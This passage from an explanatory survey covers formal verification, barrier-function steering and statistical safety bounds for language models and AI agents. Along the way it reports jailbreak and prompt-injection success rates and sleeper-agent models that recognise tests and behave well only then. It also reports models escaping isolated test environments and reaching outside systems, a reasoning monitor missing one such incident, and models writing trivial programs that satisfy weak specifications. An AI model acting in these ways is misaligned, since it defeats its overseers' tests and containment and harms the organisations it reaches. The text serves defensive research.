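ReGuard also protected other driving agents without retraining. Pandya and colleagues compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe outputs, after retraining LlamaGuard for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which isn't an option in a moving car. Agents with LlamaGuard reached the goal no more often than agents without it. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, because it had learned to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, and by then it was often too late to recover.

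The shopping agent has to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model without the safety training succeeded with five. Eight trials are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate. A 95 percent confidence interval for seven successes extends from 47 to more than 99 percent.

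In a driver-assistance experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. It gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked dangerous, which happened at 62 percent of steps. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. But Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not to choose the right manoeuvre.

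### What a learned value function loses

V ≥ 0 guarantees that a way to stay safe exists only if the value function has been proved correct. When a network has learned the function, V ≥ 0 is just the network's estimate that such a way exists. ReGuard's mistakes are mostly on the dangerous side, because it overestimates how well it can rescue the car. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which its own fallback would have failed to recover.

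A proved limit on the error would restore the guarantee. Suppose a network estimates the cart's spare distance and someone has proved that the estimate is never more than 1 metre too high. The filter could then brake fully when the estimate falls to 1 metre, and the cart would still stop in time. For ReGuard, such a proof would have to cover every text the network might read, which again requires verifying a large neural network.

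The formal definition also averages over events the agent can't foresee. If an action has a 90 percent chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10 percent chance of leading to −5, the average is 0.4 and the action passes, although it fails one time in ten. So even an exact solution wouldn't rule out failure when outcomes are random.

Pandya and colleagues name two further limits. Training needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, and many domains lack one. The long-term effect of medical advice, for example, is harder to simulate than a shop's budget. Each guardrail also works for only one fixed specification.

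### Steering the model's internal state

A filter can also act inside the network. For every token it reads or writes, each layer of a language model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers. The hidden state changes from token to token, so one can treat it as a moving object and try to keep it in a safe region. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, collect hidden states from harmless and harmful responses and train small networks to tell them apart. The output b of such a network is positive for states that look safe and negative for the others, and they use b as a barrier function. When a state z looks unsafe, their method, BarrierSteer, replaces its movement since the previous token with the nearest movement u that satisfies

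∇b(z)·u + αb(z) ≥ 0.

∇b is the slope of b, so the first term is the rate at which b changes. This is the condition the cart had to meet, applied to thousands of numbers instead of two.

Different kinds of harm can have separate barriers b₁, b₂ and so on, which the method merges into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + … )

If B ≥ 0, the sum in brackets is at most 1, so each term is at most 1 and no barrier is negative. The merged barrier is slightly too strict. With κ = 100 and two barriers both equal to 0.005, B is about −0.002, which counts as a violation.

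Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. Under their assumptions, a state inside the safe region stays there, and a state outside it returns at an exponential rate. They assume that the barriers are smooth and that the hidden state moves roughly as their simple local model predicts over a single step. The theorem also concerns only b, a classifier trained on examples. They acknowledge that it guarantees safe text only as far as b captures what people mean by "safe", and that it gives no worst-case guarantee for the text. Even if these assumptions hold, the guaranteed return can be slow. At the default α of 0.01, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only about 1 percent per token, so it could take about 69 tokens to halve, which is longer than many harmful answers.

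The measured effect is much stronger. The table gives the share of attacks that got a harmful answer, without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The classifiers had trained on the same nine kinds of attack, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, was new to them. Its success against Gemma varied widely between training runs. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. With a stronger correction (α = 1), the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2 only 2.7 percent of the time, but the model wrongly refused 77 percent of harmless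 requests, up from 28 percent.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove more about a much simpler object. An ordinary barrier function lets a system come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it. They want to keep a fixed clearance. Let h be a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token, and let ε be the clearance. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, for example

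V(h) = ln( h/(h − ε) ),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. A controller that keeps V below a finite ceiling therefore keeps h above ε. Singh and colleagues prove that theirs does so, and that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and a chosen target.

The proof covers an idealised transformer in which the layers form a continuous flow and the controller adjusts the first token continuously and without limit. It requires that the toxicity score is smooth, that the first token can always influence the score of the last, and that the starting state meets a condition on how fast h is changing. The idealised model leaves out the separate layers, rounding and random word choice of real language models, and Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed models.

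They tested the controller on a simulated transformer with two tokens. In 150 runs it never crossed the toxicity threshold, and its median closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. It used about 56 times as much control effort as the filter. In 1.3 percent of the runs, h fell below ε, which the theorem rules out. This is probably because the simulation updates the controller in steps while the theorem assumes continuous updates, though they haven't confirmed this. The cart had the same problem when it recalculated its limit only once a second.

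### How controllable the models are

All these filters assume that some available action leads to safety. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, test a version of this assumption by asking which outputs a user can get from a model at all. They treat the model as a black box, sample prompts and record the outcomes. Suppose there are N possible kinds of outcome, and count only those that occur with probability at least p. The chance that m samples all miss a particular one is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

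m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

samples (and at least N). With ten kinds of outcome, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 51 samples suffice. The result needs no knowledge of the model, but it holds only for the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled, and it ignores every outcome rarer than p.

In one experiment, a user asks for a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and gives feedback over five turns. Cheng and colleagues call a level controllable if the user can reach it from at least 90 percent of conversation openings. When the request contained no examples, none of three small models could reach every level. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Even if a model can reach a level, it may not produce that level when asked. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, while picking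 levels at random would miss by 0.33. Image models did no better on simple requests. When asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20, the best one was typically off by three or four.

None of this directly concerns dangerous behaviour, but it suggests that a fallback policy that works by instructing a model needs testing for each model and task.

### What failure-free tests can prove

The reasoning behind GenCtrl's sample size also gives a bound on how often a model fails. If a model fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the chance of N tests without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

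p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests. At one test a second, that is 95 years. Computers can run many tests at once, but somebody or something also has to judge three billion answers correctly. And a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day at that rate.

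The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) works for any number of failures. A single failure in N tests raises the upper bound from about 3/N to 4.7/N. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the interval to bound the share of attacks that a guardrail misses, and states that this requires the test attacks to be an independent random sample from the relevant population of attacks.

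A language model can pass a run of tests and still have a rare problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a small Llama model received a request for help with an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens found no harmful answer, which showed only that the probability of one was below about 5 percent. With the same budget, a search that followed the most suspicious continuations proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. If the true rate is near that figure, a tester would need more than two million samples on average to see one harmful answer.

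### Sound bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a language model gives an acceptable answer, without sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. At each step, BEAVER explores the most probable unfinished branch, and a checking program, the *oracle*, labels each finished answer as acceptable or not.

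Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" 60 percent of the time, "Sure" 30 percent and something else 10 percent. Every "Sorry" answer is acceptable, and half of the "Sure" answers leak an email address. The other half of the "Sure" answers and the remaining 10 percent are still unexplored.

- At least 60 percent of the probability belongs to acceptable answers.
- 15 percent belongs to leaks, so at most 85 percent can be acceptable.

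Further exploration narrows the gap, and the bounds are valid whenever exploration stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves all answers above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

The specification can be any fixed program that reads the answer. They used three:

- a list of 3,294 email addresses from Enron, the collapsed energy company, none of which should appear
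- a set of rules that detect insecure C and C++ code
- a classifier that scores toxicity

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as safe if acceptable answers have at least 90 percent of the probability, and as risky if they have less. It stays undecided if the bounds are too loose to establish either.

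| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. A prompt took about two minutes.

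The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. BEAVER can handle it because it only runs the network on one prompt at a time, rather than analyzing the network's internal computations over a whole range of inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of verifiers on which a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, so verification of a language model can reach that level for a single prompt and a simple property.

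The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, about two dozen words. Longer answers have far more branches and need correspondingly more computation. The bounds also assume one setting for the random choice of words, and computing them requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. An answer that passes the toxicity classifier counts as acceptable even if the classifier is wrong. BEAVER also bounds only what the model will write, whereas the Bayesian guardrail estimates the chance of harm from an action.

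Wadhwa and colleagues also applied it to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for another, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed these risks.

### Conversations and distributions of prompts

People send many different prompts, so a useful specification has to describe a population of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, verify each one with BEAVER, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that is risky. In the email task, a prompt is risky if the model responds to it by revealing one of the addresses more than a tenth of the time. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts are risky for each of the five models.

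Conversations need another kind of specification. *Containment Verification* describes C³LLM as a method that puts Clopper–Pearson intervals on the risk in conversations and exposes failures that single-question tests miss. In C³LLM's specification, as *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains, each harmful question is a point in a network, and a line joins two questions of closely related meaning. A random path that never visits a point twice gives a coherent conversation, in which each question builds on the last. The tester runs many such conversations and counts those in which the model gives a harmful answer at any turn. If 10 of 50 conversations contained a harmful answer, the 95 percent interval for the true share would run from 10 to 34 percent.

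Small risks add up over a conversation, just as errors in a world model add up over a long plan. *TRACE* (2026) shows that the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. If a certificate guarantees only that each turn is safe with some minimum probability, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe falls exponentially with its length. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups the turns into a few typical modes and separately bounds the risk of staying in a mode and the risk of moving to another. This roughly doubles the certified probability of safety, but doubling helps little when that probability is tiny.

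Chaudhary and colleagues generalise the network of questions into a programming language, Lumos. A Lumos program describes a network of concepts, a rule for drawing random parts of it, and a template that turns each part into a prompt, which may include images. The language ensures that the samples are independent, as the statistics require. C³LLM's conversations can be written as one short Lumos program. Using another program that describes road scenes, the researchers showed that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gives unsafe or incorrect advice at least 90 percent of the time when the car is turning right in the rain. Using Lumos with BEAVER to check single prompts, they also showed with 95 percent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts.

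These results guarantee that the models tested are unsafe. The same methods could certify that a model is safe, but the statistical part would again need about 3/p samples to certify a very low failure rate p.

### Adversaries and models that recognise a test

The 3/N bound applies to inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker doesn't sample from it. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model help with a weapon. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss such prompts, and the resulting bound of one in a million would be correct for random prompts. But an attacker who finds one of them succeeds every time. BarrierSteer reports a less extreme example on Gemma, where the nine standard attacks never succeeded in the tests but the attack that adapted to the defence succeeded about half the time.

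A tester can include attacks in the distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues do with 100 to 200 hostile contexts for each request. The bound then covers attacks like those included, but not new kinds invented later.

Test results can also mislead because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. *Containment Verification* cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived safety training because the models could tell training from deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case in a thousand but recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in them. Testers would then measure a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low, and running more tests would increase their confidence in that figure without correcting it.

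BEAVER is less exposed to this because it computes the probabilities from the weights and the prompt, and those probabilities are the same whether or not somebody is testing the model. But a real prompt may contain a date, a document or a web page that no tester had seen, and the bound doesn't cover a prompt that differs by even one word from the one tested.

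## Proving the software around the model

A language model only produces text. An agent can spend money or delete files because ordinary software reads that text and carries out the actions it describes. This software, the *containment layer*, is far easier to verify than a neural network. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney assume that the model may request any action, and they prove that the containment layer blocks the forbidden ones, so they don't need to prove anything about the model itself. Their guarantee covers only rules about actions, so it doesn't require a model of human biology or the economy.

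### A payment limit

Suppose an agent has a budget of $100. It requests payments of x dollars, where x can be any whole number, and the containment layer keeps a running total T. For each request, it follows this rule:

- If x > 0 and T + x ≤ 100, send the payment and add x to T.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

The total spent, T, starts at 0. An accepted payment leaves it at 100 or less, and a refused one leaves it unchanged, so T never exceeds 100. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests. If the agent has spent $60 and asks for $70, the software refuses the request, however good the agent's reasons are. The remaining money, 100 − T, corresponds to the cart's spare distance, but it doesn't shrink by itself, so refusing is always safe.

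Without the condition x > 0, the agent could request a payment of −$500. The bank would reject this, but T would fall to −500, and the agent could then spend $600. The statement "T never exceeds 100" would still be true, and a proof checker would accept the proof. But the owner cares about the money that leaves the account. Anyone who tried to prove a limit on that amount would fail, and would discover the mistake.

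### From specification to program

Real containment layers are more complicated than this rule, so Moon and Varshney split the proof in two. They write an *abstract specification*, a small state machine that contains only what the policy needs, and prove that it obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that the detailed program *refines* the specification, meaning everything the program can do corresponds to something the specification allows.

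In the payment example, the specification stores only T, while the program might store a list of past payments and add them up each time. The two are linked if T equals the sum of the list. A refinement proof has to show three things:

1. The program and the specification start out linked. Here, an empty list adds up to 0.
2. Whenever they are linked and the program takes a step, the specification can take a matching step for the same action, and they remain linked afterwards.
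3. If the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the program's.

By induction, every run of the program then has a matching run of the specification, whatever the model outputs. All runs of the specification satisfy the policy, so all runs of the program do too. This is the paper's main theorem. Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny, where they represent the AI as a procedure with no body. Dafny has no information about what such a procedure returns, so the proof has to cover every possible action.

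The refinement proof catches errors that exist only in the program. Suppose the program stores the sum as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to negative values above 2,147,483,647. If the agent has spent $60 and requests $2,147,483,647, the sum comes out as −2,147,483,589. That is below 100, so the program would try to send the payment. The specification doesn't allow that payment, so the two steps don't match and the proof fails. Tests with ordinary amounts would probably miss the error.

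To apply the theorem to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney also assume *effect exclusivity*, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, it can bypass the payment limit even though the proof is valid.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. They believe this is the first deductive verification of such a framework. Under their policy, an agent may read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny then translates the verified program into Python.

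Two Claude models wrote the specification, the description of the program and the proofs, which make up six Dafny modules. Moon and Varshney did four runs on two example agents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through an agent.

A specification written by an AI could be worthless, so each one had to pass three checks before the final proof:

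- Dafny can read the file and finds no type errors.
- The proof fails when someone removes nearly all of its content.
- The proof fails when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

Every specification passed, but one run produced an empty safety property. The agent read documents from an approved list, while the template for the safety property mentioned only files and tool calls. The language model had access to the program's code and, because the template didn't fit it, left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and nothing covered the documents. Without access to the code, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the property wasn't empty. Moon and Varshney suggest a fourth check, that every safety property applies to something that can happen.

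PocketFlow has only four kinds of action, and its verification doesn't establish that the method would work for frameworks with dozens.

### What enforcement costs

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that handles a wider interface. The system checks every action an agent proposes against a policy written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Its policies for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. The researchers proved in advance that the checking program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, so individual actions don't need their own proofs.

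Many of the rules depend on earlier events. For example, a rule may allow an exchange only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange, and each confirmation works only once. LeanGuard also records an action before carrying it out. In the payment example, if T rose only after the bank confirmed a payment, the agent could send two $60 requests in quick succession and both would pass.

Sankar and colleagues tested five language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of 1,390 simulated conversations. With it, they carried out none. The proof already implies this if the rest of the software works as intended, so the experiment mainly tests the rest. The agents completed 72.7 percent of their tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9 percent with it. When LeanGuard also explained which rule an action had broken, they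 completed 70.9 percent, which is not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard.

The downside was much greater in a second benchmark, where attackers tried to misuse the agents. The policy there let agents read data but not change anything.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through direct instructions | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful attacks through text the agent reads | 22.3% | 3.8% |
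| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The policy causes agents to complete fewer ordinary tasks, since an agent that can't change anything can't book a flight. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, agents still completed about 75 percent of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A proof can guarantee that a policy holds, but someone still has to find a policy that permits useful work.

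Sankar and colleagues also use Lean to search for a permitted action close to the refused one. If an agent has spent $60 of its $100 and tries to spend $70 more, the search can return $40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Among 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail, such as the payment method, Lean found a provably acceptable alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. So far they have tried this only on recorded refusals. In live use, it would make the gatekeeper more like a safety filter.

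*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders about what AI security needs most. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third in importance, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. This order makes sense because a proof can only enforce permissions that somebody has already worked out.

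### seL4 and the HACMS helicopter

Engineers proved this kind of containment long before AI agents existed. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps programs from interfering with one another. The seL4 proof assumes that those programs can do anything, much as Moon and Varshney assume about the AI.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compare the effort behind seL4 and other verified systems:

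| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 (code and proof together) | | 3 |

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the microkernel and 11 on the proof. It spent another nine on tools and methods. If proof effort grew only in proportion to program size, proving a million-line program would take about 1,100 person-years. seL4 may be an unusually hard case, partly because it is difficult to write down what a microkernel should do. Fisher and colleagues recommend concentrating on the parts that protect the rest of the software rather than verifying everything.

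HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this advice on real vehicles, including a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and they found serious vulnerabilities in every one. The researchers then rebuilt the software. They ran verified, security-critical code on the same computer as an unverified Linux system that processed camera images, and used seL4 to isolate them from each other.

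For the next test, the hackers received full administrator rights inside the Linux part. After six weeks, they had neither broken out of it nor disrupted the vehicles. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight and completely disabled the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

This is a close precedent for containing an untrusted AI agent, because the attackers already controlled one part of the system. The test excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. The attackers achieved no breach in six weeks, but more capable ones might have. Still, the test checked whether the proof's assumptions held well enough on real aircraft, which the proof itself couldn't do.

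The researchers later added a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a permitted area. A control theorist would call it a safety filter. The proof about the seL4 microkernel ensures that other software can't tamper with the filter or switch it off.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the approach is possible in principle. She adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, but she expects AI tools to change that.

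### Bugs beneath the proof

CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, shows where errors remain after verification. In 2011, researchers reported finding 325 bugs by testing C compilers on random programs. Some were in CompCert, but only in an unverified early stage and in its description of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of computer time found no errors in the verified part. Fisher and colleagues cite CompCert as an example of what happens when a proof's assumptions are wrong.

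The verified version of PocketFlow relies on many such assumptions. Users have to trust Dafny, the translation into Python, Python itself, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the containment layer inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a program can do. But sandboxes can have bugs too. In 2026, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. That July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. If someone could build the provably compliant hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, it would remove some of these assumptions.

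### Effects outside the interface

The guarantee is strongest when the interface offers a few precise actions. Many agents can instead run arbitrary computer commands, and a single command can do almost anything, so a rule that allows or forbids all of them is either too weak or too strict. LeanGuard can't determine what such commands do, so it blocks them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each command in isolation to observe its effects, then applies them only if a policy with formally proved properties allows them. This requires trusting the operating system.

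Effects can also bypass the interface without anyone noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

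Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection. The models used an open path, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic didn't find the first three incidents until July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs. In August, it found the earliest incident, which had happened in January, in records that the first review had missed.

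The public accounts mention no formal proof of containment for these environments, so the incidents aren't a failure of formal verification. But a proof about the software around the models would probably have assumed there was no other route to the internet. The proof checker would have accepted that proof even though the connection was open.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the models in real time. Formal verification could help modestly here, because a careful proof lists its assumptions, each of which people can then check on the actual machines.

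The incidents also show an advantage of checks that look only at actions. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as therefore harmless. A payment limit isn't affected by the model's reasoning, but it works only if the payments pass through it.

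### Harm through words

Almost every useful agent must be allowed to write to people, and a rule about actions can't be used to distinguish good advice from bad. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. They hope to combine this guarantee with probabilistic bounds on what a model writes, such as those from BEAVER.

Many attacks can still succeed with LeanGuard in place. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lies in the reply itself succeeded 41.0 percent of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2 percent with it. In medicine, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded between 21 and 37 percent of the time. They included manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, which an agent can do just by giving the wrong answer.

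A person who trusts the agent can also do things that the agent can't. An agent with a $100 budget can advise its user to transfer $10,000 to a fraudster. If the user does so, no payment request reaches the containment layer, and the proof that the agent stays within its budget remains correct.

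## AI-written proofs and the writing of specifications

The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its proof, and Omohundro expects AI to make such work quick and cheap. This has largely come true for small programs, as long as somebody supplies the specification.

The main evidence comes from tests of vericoding, in which AI writes both a program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured the success rates that Tegmark quotes. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. The model fills in the missing program and proof for a specification, and a verifier checks the result. If the check fails, the model can use the error messages to try again, usually up to five attempts in all. A script also looks for cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, which would make any claim provable.

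| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark's figures come from the middle column, so no single model did that well. On an easier task, proving an existing program correct, the best single model reached 89 percent. Tegmark says success at this task rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year, but the 68 was one model's score and the 96 was the combined score of several.

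Progress since then has been fast. On *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, the strongest of ten models wrote correct programs for 97.5 percent of the problems, adequate specifications for 57.2 percent and valid proofs for 13.8 percent. It produced all three for 6.8 percent. Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every theorem for every problem, 1,325 in all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

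The two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier models had one attempt at each proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 versions and wrote its proofs in Lean instead of Verus. So Serbanuta and colleagues also gave it the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 49, with up to ten attempts at each. It may have seen some of those proofs in training, because they were public, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

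Whole software projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 90 minutes for each of 43 projects, which had 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Most of the remaining proofs needed facts that hold across many functions at once, and the agent hadn't found those facts. The test didn't include Opus 5.5, so the best score today may well be higher.

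### Why success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter

AI has meanwhile proved much harder mathematical theorems. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions that Lean can check, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

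These results make it hard to argue that finding proofs will remain the bottleneck. But mathematicians agreed on what VP ≠ VNP means long before anyone could prove it, and the statement will never need an update, whereas every program needs its own specification. Perhaps only one person has read that specification carefully, and it has to change whenever the program's purpose does. Ye and colleagues add that proofs about software have a different structure from mathematical proofs because they depend on executable code, data types and side effects.

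For physical systems, the statement being proved also has to match the world. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) discusses it in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Even with this proof, only experiments can show that nature follows the theory, just as only experiments can show that a cart's brakes behave as modeled.

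### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order: for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and a proof checker would correctly accept it.

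Adding requirements rules this program out, but it takes several to rule out every wrong program. The table shows what a wrong program could still return for the input [3, 1, 3], which should become [1, 3, 3]. Each row includes the requirements from the rows above it.

| Requirement | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
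| Every value in the output occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in the input occurs in the output | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | None |

With the last requirement, only one output is possible for each input. The smallest value must come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

Even this specification doesn't limit the running time. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes verified programs, written by a model, that didn't use the algorithm or run at the speed that the prompt asked for. When programs had to follow the prompt as well as pass verification, the success rate of Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny fell by about 15 percent.

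The case for proof is that nobody has to trust the AI, so the specification has to exclude every bad program by itself, even though a helpful AI would presumably sort the list anyway. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that models had written trivial programs where the specification allowed them. About 9 percent of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language.

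### How often specifications are wrong

Experts miss such mistakes too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates in the result. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it because it omits the requirement that the result include every element the lists share.

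*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. It found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases the mistake was in expressing the idea in Lean, most commonly by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for every list.

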